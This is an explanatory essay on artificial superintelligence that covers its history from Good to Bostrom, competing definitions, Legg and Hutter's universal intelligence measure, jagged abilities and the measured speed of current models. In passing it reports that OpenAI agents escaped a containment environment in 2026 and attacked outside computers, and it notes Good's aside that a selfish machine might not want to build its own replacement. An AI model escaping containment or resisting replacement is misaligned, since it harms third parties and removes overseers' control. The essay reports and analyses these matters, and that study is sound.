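# Artificial superintelligence: what it means, how fast and how numerous it could be, and whether there would be only one

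## Where the idea comes from and the terms it needs

Artificial superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual work, from scientific research and engineering to persuasion and political strategy. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that can do most intellectual tasks about as well as a typical human. A narrow superhuman AI beats every human, but only in one field, as the best Go programs do. The idea of superintelligence goes back to the 1950s, and for decades it was discussed mainly by a small number of mathematicians, philosophers and science-fiction writers. Companies are now openly trying to build it, and legislators have begun to write bills about it.

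### Some working vocabulary

An AI *model* is a very large set of numbers, called weights, together with the program that uses them to turn an input (a question, say) into an output (an answer). Developers *train* a model by starting with more or less random weights and using an automatic procedure to adjust them over enormous quantities of text and practice problems until the outputs are good. They can then *run* the model, which means applying the finished weights to new inputs. Training costs far more than a single run, roughly as a doctor's years at medical school cost far more than ten minutes with a patient.

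An *instance* is one running copy of a model, with its own input, memory and task. Two people who open the same chat program are using two instances of one model, and a mistake in one conversation doesn't affect the other. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, that a computer can copy an AI's memory along with its program. Unlike a new human colleague, the new copy then starts with everything the old one had learned on the job.

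Training and running a model both use *compute*, the computing power that chips supply, which engineers count in arithmetic operations (FLOP). A company with a fixed stock of chips has to divide them between training its next model and running more instances of the current one. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the last decade, according to figures that Genewein and colleagues cite.

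A model that answers questions becomes an *AI agent* when someone gives it a goal and some means of acting (a web browser, an email account, a command line) and lets it take many steps without asking for approval before each one. For example, a chatbot can list the trains to Edinburgh, but an agent can also compare the fares, buy the ticket and put the journey in your calendar.

*Alignment* concerns which goals an AI pursues. An aligned AI has goals that agree with what people want, and it matters a good deal whether those people are the developer, the user, or everyone the AI's actions affect. For example, a skilled taxi driver who takes a longer route to raise the fare is badly aligned with his passenger, though he may be very well aligned with the taxi firm.

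The last term is *recursive self-improvement*, which means AI speeding up the research that produces better AI, which then speeds up the research further. Most of the dramatic claims about superintelligence depend on it. Machinists do a mild version of this when they use a lathe to cut the parts for a more accurate lathe. The loop can be partial, as when one model prepares better training data for its successor, or in principle complete, with AI doing all of the research.

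The speed of such a loop depends on how the AI's quality affects its rate of improvement. Let *x* be the quality of the AI that does the research. If *x* grows by a constant percentage each year (*dx/dt = kx*), growth is exponential, and every doubling takes the same time. If the percentage growth rate also rises in proportion to *x* (*dx/dt = kx²*), each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes twelve months, the next takes six, then three, and infinitely many doublings fit within two years. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth and the date at which *x* becomes infinite a singularity. Genewein and colleagues credit the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff with first applying the idea to AI, in 1985.

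Nothing physical becomes infinite, and Genewein and colleagues call sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption. They expect frictions to turn the curve into an S-curve long before the singular date, because even fully automated researchers would have to wait for experiments, training runs, chips and power stations. They also say that nobody knows where on the curve those frictions would start to slow growth. Early growth would look the same whether the curve later flattened just above human level or far above it.

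### Good's argument

People described the loop long before anyone could build it. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early writings, quotes Alan Turing, who expected in 1951 that thinking machines "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". It also includes a 1959 remark by the British statistician I. J. Good that people could have a good enough machine design a better one.

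Good gave his fullest early sketch of the idea in a short essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962). He thought the main difficulty was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. From there, the builders could probably match a human baby at many times the expense, and "the baby Newton and better" for a small percentage more. They would then educate the machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. He thought an explosive development in science would follow, by which he meant one far faster than any before.

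The version that everyone cites came in Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It is only a few lines long, and it runs like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design machines better than itself.
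4. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

The fourth step is the weak one. A machine that is better than any human at designing machines will, by definition, produce better designs than humans can. It does not follow that its successor will be much better or arrive quickly, or that the next improvement will be no harder to find. If each step is harder than the last by more than the new machine has gained in skill, the improvements will eventually stop, a possibility Good rules out when he writes "unquestionably".

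He had thought about some ways it could fail. One note to the 1962 essay raises the possibility that a brain above a certain size, real or artificial, would have organisational problems it could not overcome, as businesses and countries can. In the essay, he accepted that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, but thought it "odds on" that it did not. He also noticed that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, and suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. The volume's editor added that some scientific problems might remain unsolved for a very long time, even with a very good artificial intelligence.

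Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine too early. In 1962 he guessed 1978, and in 1965 he thought it more probable than not that someone would build it within the twentieth century. These errors are evidence that he underestimated the difficulty of building the first machine, but they have little bearing on his argument, which assumes that machine exists. His guess about its design has held up better. He believed it would most likely incorporate "vast artificial neural circuitry", and today's leading models are artificial neural networks.

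### Vinge and Bostrom

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge took up Good's passage at a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center sponsored. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. To pin himself down he added that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He borrowed the word "singularity" from a remark by the mathematician John von Neumann about accelerating progress, and used it for the point beyond which our models of the future stop working. (The sense is looser than the mathematical one. Vinge's singularity needs no infinite quantity, only minds that we can't predict.)

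Vinge thought that Good had the mechanism right but had avoided its consequence. He argued that a machine of the kind Good described would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. He also doubted that laws could stop the development, because every advance in automation carries an economic or military advantage, and a country that forbids such advances merely "assures that someone else will get them first".

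Vinge described how his prediction could fail. If the brain turned out to need vastly more computing power than most people supposed, or if engineers could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s. The world would have some very powerful computers but no runaway. The thirty years he allowed ended in 2023 without a generally recognised superhuman intelligence, but his outer date of 2030 is still ahead, and hardware progress did not level off as he described.

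Vinge already used "superintelligence" as a familiar word. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it explicitly and based his forecast on something closer to a calculation. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) estimated that the brain performs roughly 10¹⁷ operations per second, based on about 10¹¹ neurons, each with some 5,000 synapses carrying around a hundred signals a second at perhaps five bits per signal. The roboticist Hans Moravec had estimated only 10¹⁴ by extrapolating from the processing the retina is known to do. With chips doubling in speed every twelve to eighteen months, Bostrom expected the best supercomputers to pass the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between 2015 and 2024.

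The lower forecast came true. In a 2005 postscript, Bostrom noted that an IBM machine had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, enough to match the human brain, at least by Moravec's estimate, but he reported no dramatic breakthrough in general AI. He had always said that software was also needed, and had offered "a wild guess" that neuroscience would take fifteen years to supply the principles. By 2008 he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 at under 50 percent.

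More of the later debate comes from Bostrom's claim about what happens *after* human level. He expected superintelligence to follow soon, for several reasons. One is Good's loop, in which AIs help to build better AIs. Another is faster hardware. If hardware doubles in speed every eighteen months, a human-level AI running on it with unchanged software would, after a few doublings, think many times faster than a human. Bostrom also pointed to copying. Once one AI has mastered a field, others can load its weights and have the same mastery at once, whereas every human expert has to learn from the beginning. The points about speed and copying don't depend on self-improvement, so a critic who rejects the intelligence explosion still has to answer them.

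Bostrom's 2014 book, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, brought this to a general audience. Brundage (2015), reviewing it for the journal *Futures*, says it follows its subtitle, beginning with the ways superintelligence might come about. Bostrom then argues that such a system would be very hard to control. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, an article from the same autumn, Bostrom (2014) says it is difficult to predict when human-level machines will arrive, but he expects superintelligence "shortly thereafter".

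### From philosophy to politics

Sam Altman, now the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2015 that the book was the best thing he had read on the risks of AI. In 2024 Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI to co-found Safe Superintelligence, a company whose only intended product is a safe superintelligence, and in 2025 Meta, the owner of Facebook, named its new AI division Meta Superintelligence Labs. That October hundreds of public figures, including Nobel laureates and former security officials, signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. Public concern grew sharply in 2026, after OpenAI agents escaped the closed environment meant to contain them and attacked outside computers. U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders and Congressman Greg Casar then proposed a Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which lists recursive self-improvement among the precursors of superintelligence.

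No system is generally accepted as superintelligent. Genewein and colleagues, who work at one of the companies building the leading models, judge that current models are already superhuman in many respects "but not yet general enough" to count even as AGI, which they set at the level of a median human on most cognitive tasks. They mention AI runs that produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in one batch, and another that translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. Few humans could match either feat, but a narrow superhuman system could in principle do the same, so neither shows the breadth that AGI requires.

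Good's 1962 essay covers, in a few paragraphs, most of what people now argue about. He supposed that machines would communicate with one another far faster than a human committee can, and that if the links between them were close enough, whether they counted as one machine or several would be "a matter of definition". He wanted there eventually to be only one, under the control of the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. He also imagined that if America and Russia built the first two, the machines would meet at a summit conference and decide to join together.

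He left three questions open: what a machine would have to do to count as superintelligent; how many such systems there would be, given that one model can run as many instances; and whether one of them would come to dominate the rest.

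## Definitions of superintelligence and how it differs from general AI

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Most later definitions also compare the machine with humans, but they differ on which humans it must beat, at which tasks, and by how much. As a result, one author may call a machine AGI that another would call superintelligent. *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists a published definition that requires AGI to perform all human cognitive skills better than the smartest humans. By the median-human standard of Genewein and colleagues, such a machine would have qualified as AGI long before it reached that level.

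### Better than whom?

In 1998 Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. His 2014 book defined it as one that greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest, without specifying which humans. If it means typical humans, the standard is much lower, since any competent lawyer already greatly exceeds a typical human at law.

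Other authors name an elite. Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, describes an AI that is "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields". Researchers at Google DeepMind tried to be more exact. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, grade AI systems by how they compare with people at a task:

- Level 1 (Emerging): equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human
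- Level 2 (Competent): at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults
- Level 3 (Expert): at least the 90th percentile
- Level 4 (Exceptional): at least the 99th percentile
- Level 5 (Superhuman): better than 100 percent of humans

A narrow system's level is the one it reaches on the single task it performs. A general system's level is the one it reaches on most tasks, so a system at Level 4 on some tasks can still be Level 2 overall. In this scheme, an artificial superintelligence is a general system at Level 5.

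The percentiles refer to adults who have the skill in question. An AI that writes English is compared only with people who are literate and fluent in it. This makes Level 2 harder to reach than it sounds. In organic chemistry, for example, an AI has to match the median organic chemist rather than the median adult, who knows almost nothing about the subject. Genewein and colleagues equate their own AGI, at "median human-level", with Level 2, although the two standards differ for any skill that takes years to learn.

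The *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) was signed by public figures and released on October 22 by the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, according to an Asia Times article by one of the signatories. Its single sentence calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported the idea. A paragraph of context describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". "All humans" could mean each human separately or all of them working together, and the difference is enormous. No individual could build an airliner from scratch, but Airbus builds hundreds a year. A public appeal can leave this open, but a law enforcing the prohibition would have to specify which meaning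 applies.

Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* defines a superintelligence as a system that outperforms collective human expertise. Genewein and colleagues also use a group as the benchmark, a hypothetical team of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology and textbooks of 2010. A superintelligence must reliably outperform this team and finish in a tenth of the time or less. For a team of 10,000, that means matching 100,000 years of expert work in one year. The human team can be whatever size works best, so at tasks that groups do badly, such as writing a novel, the machine has to beat the best novelist.

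Genewein and colleagues fix the technology at 2010 because humans with better tools are harder to beat. In the extreme case, people could match a superintelligence at any task by first building one and then giving it the task. They stipulate that their team of experts could not do this within the ten years. That seems reasonable, because in the decade after 2010 the actual field only got as far as GPT-3, even with much faster chips by the end.

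Genewein and colleagues also considered a "human obsolescence" definition, under which a system is superintelligent if it performs virtually the same alone as it does with a large group of humans. Chess is already close to this, because a grandmaster who advises the best chess program adds little or nothing to its play. The definition has the advantage of not needing a date or headcount. They rejected it partly because it sets a higher bar, perhaps a much higher one. People may still add something to a powerful AI's work long after it has overtaken every unaided team. They also thought the definition could wrongly suggest that humans would be obsolete. Even if humans had no cognitive work left to add, they would still be needed to use the system for things they find worthwhile.

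### At what, and by how much?

The definitions don't list the tasks that "virtually all" and "essentially all" refer to. Morris and colleagues acknowledge this, and leave undecided which tasks belong in the test, what proportion a system has to pass, and whether the humans in the comparison may use tools, including AI tools. They expect the required proportion to be very high but below 100 percent, since we call individual humans generally intelligent even though they are bad at some things. It is easier to show that a system falls short, because a tester only has to find tasks that people can typically do and the system can't.

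"Levels of AGI" doesn't require a superintelligence to have a body, though the ability to do physical tasks would make it more general. It doesn't require consciousness or humanlike thinking either, because it grades what a system can do and ignores how the system does it. The system also doesn't have to be in use, so a superintelligence that a company kept in a locked laboratory would still count. Autonomy, meaning how much a system does without human direction, has a separate scale. The paper does require some abilities that regulate the others, such as learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help.

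The scheme sorts systems into only two classes, narrow and general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel criticize this division and replace it with five levels of generality. Their criticism seems right, because a program that plays every board game is broader than one that plays only Go, yet both are far narrower than a system that can also draft a contract and diagnose a rash.

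Bostrom's 1998 definition of superintelligence includes general wisdom among the fields in which a superintelligence excels, along with scientific creativity and social skills. His 2014 book separates superintelligence from wisdom, which he takes to be the ability to get the important things approximately right. Pollock's *Superintelligence*, a page of notes on the book, reproduces the passage. Bostrom imagines a large organisation of well-coordinated workers who can run most kinds of business and invent most kinds of technology, but who neglect the risk of a catastrophe that destroys everything. He writes that such an organisation, with enough ability, would still be a superintelligence. The later view fits current usage better, since much of the worry about superintelligence concerns extremely capable systems that pursue something foolish or terrible.

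Definitions differ on how far a superintelligence must surpass humans. Bostrom uses "greatly", the *Statement* uses "significantly", and Suleyman (2025), in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, a post by the head of Microsoft's AI division, uses "far beyond" human performance. Morris and colleagues set no margin. Their scale uses percentiles, which stop at 100, so a system slightly better than the best human at every task would be at Level 5, and so would one a thousand times better. Genewein and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring the margin in human labour, as the number of experts and the amount of time needed to match a result, which has no upper limit.

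| Definition | Better than whom | At what | By how much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | Any human, however clever | Every intellectual activity | Far |
| Bostrom, 1998 | The best human brains | Practically every field | Much |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Humans | Virtually all domains of interest | Greatly |
| Morris and colleagues | 100 percent of humans | Most cognitive tasks, proportion left open | Any margin |
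| *Statement on Superintelligence* | All humans | Essentially all cognitive tasks | Significantly |
| Genewein and colleagues | Tens of thousands of experts over ten years | Virtually all tasks and domains | Reliably, and at least ten times faster |

### Quality superintelligence

Bostrom's book also distinguishes three forms of superintelligence, according to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot do at all, though it need not be better or faster at what humans already do.

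Bostrom explains quality superintelligence by comparing species. A chimpanzee that thought a thousand times faster still couldn't do algebra, and neither could a thousand chimpanzees together, because they lack some capacity that algebra needs. He also compares humans who have a particular mental capacity with humans who lack it. For example, people with severe face blindness can be brilliant in other ways and still fail to recognise a friend's face, however long they look at it. A quality superintelligence would have some capacity that no human has ever had, so all of us would be limited in a similar way compared with it.

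The words "in practice" matter because a patient human with enough paper could, in principle, carry out by hand every step of any program that a computer can run, including a superintelligent one. She would need far longer than the age of the universe, and she wouldn't understand the result. So a quality superintelligence does things that no human, and no realistic group of humans, would ever get done, even though those things are logically possible for humans.

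The passage that Pollock reproduces describes in general terms the problems that would need superintelligence. They have many parts that depend on one another, and nobody can check one step of the solution without having the others, so a large team can't divide up the work. Solving them might also take new concepts too deep or too complicated for people to discover or use. Bostrom suggests that some scientific breakthroughs, some kinds of art and some strategic thinking may be like this. He also speculates that philosophy has made such slow progress because the human brain is badly suited to it, and compares our most celebrated philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs.

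It is hard to say how much weight to put on this. The argument from other species shows that a difference in kind is possible, since one exists between chimpanzees and us, but it doesn't show that another lies above us. Perhaps language, writing and mathematics already let humans represent anything worth representing, and the only improvements left are in speed, memory and numbers. The speculation about philosophy can't settle this, because philosophy might be slow for other reasons, such as a shortage of evidence. *Superintelligence 5* also raises the difficulty that nobody knows how to multiply quality by a number, so "ten times as deep" lacks the clear meaning of "ten times as fast".

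The form a superintelligence takes may matter less for forecasting than it seems to. Bostrom says the forms differ in *direct reach*, the problems each can solve as it stands, but not in *indirect reach*, because any of them could eventually build the others. For example, a fast mind of human quality could use its extra time to invent one of higher quality.

### A definition without humans in it

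Every definition so far uses humans as the ruler. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted one that would work for dogs, flies, chess programs and machines of any strength. An IQ score wouldn't do, because it only ranks a person against some larger group. They surveyed informal definitions of intelligence by experts and condensed them into a short phrase: an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Then they turned the phrase into a formula:

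Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

Each symbol corresponds to a part of the phrase.

- π is the *agent*. Formally it is a rule that takes everything the agent has seen and done so far and gives the probability of each possible next action. It may describe a program, an animal or a person pressing buttons.
- μ is an *environment*, which is a rule that takes the same history and gives the probabilities of what the agent sees next and how much reward it gets. Any game, exam or job can be an environment, and the way it hands out reward sets the goal.
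- E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the *Kolmogorov complexity* of the environment: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a very short program can print it. A long random string has high complexity, because any program that prints it has to contain more or less the whole string.
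- Υ(π), the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

The factor 2^(−K(μ)) is a weight that halves with each extra bit of complexity, so simple environments count for more than complicated ones. Legg and Hutter need unequal weights because E is infinite and an equal average over it makes no sense. They favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. People asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10. The polynomial 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also fits the first four terms, but it gives 58. We count 10 as the intelligent answer, and the weights give higher scores to agents that reason the same way.

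To see how the formula works, suppose that only two environments exist. In the first, the agent repeatedly guesses the number of heads in a toss of two fair coins, and the rewards for correct guesses shrink each round so that they add up to 1. The second is a single game of chess against a strong opponent, with a reward of 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. If the first environment takes 5 bits to describe and the second takes 10 (real descriptions would be much longer), their weights are 1/32 and 1/1,024.

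One agent, the specialist, is a superb chess program that knows nothing about coins and always guesses zero heads, which is right a quarter of the time. Another, the generalist, works out that one head is the best guess, which is right half the time, but it rarely wins at chess.

| | Reward from coins (weight 1/32) | Reward from chess (weight 1/1,024) | Universal intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.0088 |
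| Generalist | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.0157 |

The generalist gets nearly twice the score, although it loses almost every game. Legg and Hutter likewise judge that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, has very low universal intelligence, below that of a simple program that keeps a table of its actions and the rewards that followed. If the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers rewrote it.

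AIXI is the agent with the highest possible score. It starts by treating every computable environment as a possible description of its situation, with the weights as initial probabilities. After each observation, it lowers the probability of the environments that predicted something else. It then considers every possible future and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI is optimal only in the weighted average, so other agents can do better in some environments. For example, a stranger might lay out twenty $10 notes and give you each one if you say yes, while secretly planning to shoot you if you say yes to the thirteenth. Legg and Hutter point out that yes is still the intelligent answer, though somebody not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might survive by luck.

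Nobody can build AIXI or compute Υ exactly, because nobody can compute K. To prove that a program is the shortest one that describes an environment, you would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of those run for a very long time, and you would have to know whether they will eventually produce the right output or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can decide this. Any program you find that describes the environment gives you an upper limit on K, but in general you can't know whether a shorter one exists. The sum also runs over infinitely many environments, so any practical test can only sample a few of them.

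The score also depends on the programming language, because the length of the shortest program does. Switching languages changes every length by at most a fixed number of bits, which Legg and Hutter expect to be small for reasonable choices. But each extra bit halves the weight, so even a modest change can reorder the scores. Genewein and colleagues mention another criticism, that an average over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure for systems that have to be useful in this one. In my toy example, chess took 10 bits. If it took 1,000 bits more than the coin game, its share of the score would be negligible, and the same would be true of medicine or law.

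The formula gives a continuous scale with AIXI at the top, and it doesn't mark the point where superintelligence begins. Legg and Hutter don't know where humans would fall on this scale. They suspect that people, whose brains are specialised for their own senses, might not score very high compared with some learning programs. Genewein and colleagues therefore use the measure only to support the claim that general intelligence comes in degrees and extends well above the human level. They set their thresholds by comparison with people.

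### Is intelligence one quantity?

Keep the Future Human makes two objections to the idea of "human-level" AI. Human ability at any given task varies so much that there is no single human level. Intelligence also has many dimensions, and a machine will be far above people in some while still far below them in others. If that's right, a phrase like "more intelligent than humans" might have no definite meaning, just as there is no definite sense in which a Swiss army knife is better than a spoon.

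Psychologists can use a single score for human intelligence because human abilities are correlated. A person who is good at verbal puzzles is usually above average with patterns and numbers too, and Legg and Hutter note that the standard tests, properly applied, all measure approximately the same thing. Machine abilities need not be correlated, and in today's machines they are much less so than in humans. Pocket calculators, for example, were superhuman at arithmetic half a century ago but could do nothing else.

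A system can meet the definitions of superintelligence even if intelligence can't be reduced to a single score. Suppose that we grade performance at three tasks from 0 to 10, and the best human gets 7 on each. If system A gets 10, 10 and 2, people will disagree about whether it is better than the human overall, because that depends on how much they care about the third task. The definitions describe systems more like B, which gets 9, 8 and 8. B is better than the human at every task, so it comes out ahead no matter how anyone weights them.

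This reply works, but it doesn't rank systems like A, which are the kind that exist. It also becomes vague when a definition says "virtually all" tasks, because somebody then has to decide how to count them, such as whether chess is one task or each opening is a separate one. Nor does the reply cover every claim about superintelligence. The growth equations for recursive self-improvement treat the quality of an AI as one number, *x*, that can double, so anyone who relies on them has to say what *x* is. The most promising candidate is something narrower than intelligence, such as the speed at which the AI does AI research.

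Researchers call uneven abilities *jagged*. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) measures this unevenness. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and it divides cognition into ten areas, including reasoning, memory and perception, each worth 10 percent of the total. GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 57 percent. GPT-5 did well in areas that depend on knowledge and very badly at storing long-term memories. A high total can hide a serious weakness. A system with perfect scores in nine areas and zero in memory would get 90 percent, although a person who forgot everything overnight couldn't hold most office jobs. The scale also ends at 100 percent, so it can't be used to distinguish a very good AGI from a superintelligence.

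AI performance can also be uneven within a single kind of task. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) stresses that a model can answer one question correctly and then confidently give a wrong answer to a nearly identical one. It cites a field experiment in which AI substantially improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and worsened it on others that appeared similar. So "superhuman at mathematics" can accurately describe a model's average or best results without reliably predicting whether its next answer will be correct.

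### Three test cases

AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat one of the world's strongest Go players in 2016, is the easy case. No definition counts it as a superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues exclude it by name, Legg and Hutter's formula would give it a very low score for the same reason as Deep Blue, and Morris and colleagues class it as narrow. (They put it at Level 4, just short of superhuman, and save Level 5 for its successor AlphaZero.)

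The definitions differ on how to classify a system that is as good as a human expert at everything but better at nothing. Good's definition, Bostrom's 1998 definition and the *Statement* all exclude it from superintelligence because it doesn't surpass the best humans at anything. Bostrom's 2014 definition might include it, if "humans" means typical humans. Morris and colleagues would call it an Expert or Exceptional AGI, depending on which experts it matches. *Keep the Future Human* counts it as "full" AGI if it matches top experts. Genewein and colleagues place it between AGI and superintelligence, but concede that it is arguably a form of superintelligence too.

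No human is an expert in everything, so a system that matched experts in every field would be superhuman in breadth compared with any individual, even if only one copy were running. Designing a vaccine factory, for example, takes immunology, chemical engineering, law and finance. A system with expert knowledge of all four would do that job better than any individual could, though not necessarily better than a good team of four. We can therefore describe such a system as "at expert level and above it in nothing" only if we compare it with teams or leave out every task that crosses fields, which would exclude a lot of real work.

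The strongest models of 2026 are like system A. Genewein and colleagues list AI runs that constructed a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, and others that found nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux kernel that would let an ordinary user take over a machine, and drafted fixes for them. No individual could do all of that, and few could do any of it. Genewein and colleagues also find that today's models are clearly weak at learning continually from experience, handling very long tasks, and planning robustly. The first weakness resembles the memory problem that Hendrycks and colleagues found in GPT-5, so although the overall scores from 2025 are out of date, at least one weakness from that year seems to remain. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* similarly describes systems that beat the smartest humans in some of the hardest intellectual competitions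 but are still "spikey", with serious weaknesses.

These models are not superintelligent under any of the definitions, in most cases because they lack the required breadth. They fall short of Bostrom's "virtually all" and the *Statement*'s "essentially all" on planning and long tasks. The group of 2010 experts is a higher bar still, although the models may already be near it on a few individual problems. Whether they are AGI is more debatable. Genewein and colleagues say they are not. Under the scheme of Morris and colleagues, the answer depends on what share of tasks counts as "most" and on how strictly one applies the condition that a general system can learn new skills. Legg and Hutter's measure can't settle the question, because nobody can compute it and because it scores an agent that learns as it goes, whereas a model's weights normally stay fixed after training.

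These definitions treat all weaknesses alike. A system far better than any human at AI research, breaking into computers and persuasion would not count as a superintelligence under any of them if it were hopeless at writing long novels and running a restaurant. It could still be more dangerous than a system slightly better than us at everything. Morris and colleagues similarly note that an AI that becomes strong in chemical engineering before ethical reasoning may be dangerous.

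## Speed: what faster thinking would and would not give

A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. It is the easiest of Bostrom's three forms to define, because you can measure speed without a theory of what better thinking would be like. But you could time at least four different things, and people often quote a large number for one of them as if it applied to the others.

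- *Switching speed* is how often a basic component, such as a neuron or a transistor, can change its state.
- *Output speed* is how many words a system writes per second.
- *Task time* is how long it takes to finish a piece of work.
- *Rate of progress* is how quickly a field such as biology advances when these systems do the research.

Machines beat people by a factor of millions in switching speed. Their lead in the other three is far smaller.

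### Neurons, chips and words

A neuron can fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a processor runs billions of cycles a second. *Superintelligence 5* puts the ratio at ten million. It also gives a ratio of about two million for the speed of signals between components, since the fastest nerve fibres carry them at roughly 120 metres a second and light travels at nearly 300,000 kilometres a second. In an essay for the website Edge, Bostrom used a round figure of one million for the speed of an artificial neuron relative to a biological one.

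These ratios don't measure how fast a machine would think, because the brain's hundred billion neurons all work at once, and a chip needs an enormous number of small calculations to reproduce what they do together. If the brain performs 10¹⁷ operations per second, as Bostrom estimated in 1998, a chip that performed 10¹⁵ would simulate it a hundred times slower than real time, even though the chip's transistors switch millions of times faster than neurons. If Moravec's estimate of 10¹⁴ is right, the same chip would simulate the brain ten times faster than real time.

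We can measure how fast language models write. They write in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and an English token averages about three-quarters of a word. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, measured about 91 tokens per second for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives 52.8 for Claude Opus 5, with a fast mode at roughly 2.5 times that, and *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed* gives 78.1 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model. People speak at about 150 words a minute, or roughly 3.3 tokens per second.

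| Model | Tokens per second | Words per minute | Multiple of human speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 52.8 | 2,400 | 16 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78.1 | 3,500 | 23 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 91 | 4,100 | 27 |
| Claude Opus 5, fast mode | about 132 | 5,900 | 40 |

These multiples fall within the range in *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei's 2024 essay on the benefits of AI, which estimates that a powerful AI would absorb information and act at 10 to 100 times human speed. He based this on the models of the time, which could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps twenty. He said that larger models tend to be slower and better chips tend to make them faster, and that the two effects had roughly cancelled out. A 500-word page in twenty seconds is about 33 tokens per second, so the models in the table are 1.5 to 4 times as fast. A forecast that AI will write ten thousand times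 faster than people needs a reason to expect that gains from better chips will start to far exceed the slowdown from larger models.

The models that generate text fastest aren't the most capable. In one edition of Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard*, Celeris-1 and Mercury 2.5 rank highest for output speed, while Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5 rank highest for intelligence.

### How long the work takes

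A model that writes quickly can still be slow to finish, because it may write a lot of intermediate reasoning before it answers. The tasks in AA-Briefcase, a test by Artificial Analysis, include producing financial models and board presentations within realistic projects that last several weeks. Claude Fable 5 wrote about 139,000 tokens per task, which took 25.5 minutes at 91 tokens per second. Running its software tools took another 3.1 minutes, for a total of about 28.5. Claude Opus 4.8 took about 23 minutes, and GPT-5.5, at its "xhigh" setting, took 11.

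Newer models don't always finish sooner. Claude Opus 5 at its highest setting averaged 36.2 minutes on these tasks, about 50 percent longer than Opus 4.8, mostly because it took more turns (103 against 55), according to Artificial Analysis. On a different set of tests, Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6 Astra matched the score of Claude Fable 5.1 with 27,000 tokens per task instead of 78,000. If the two wrote at the same rate, Astra would finish in about a third of the time. But Astra can be slow to start. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max)* reports a wait of 208 seconds for the first word of an answer, compared with a median of 15 seconds for models in its price range.

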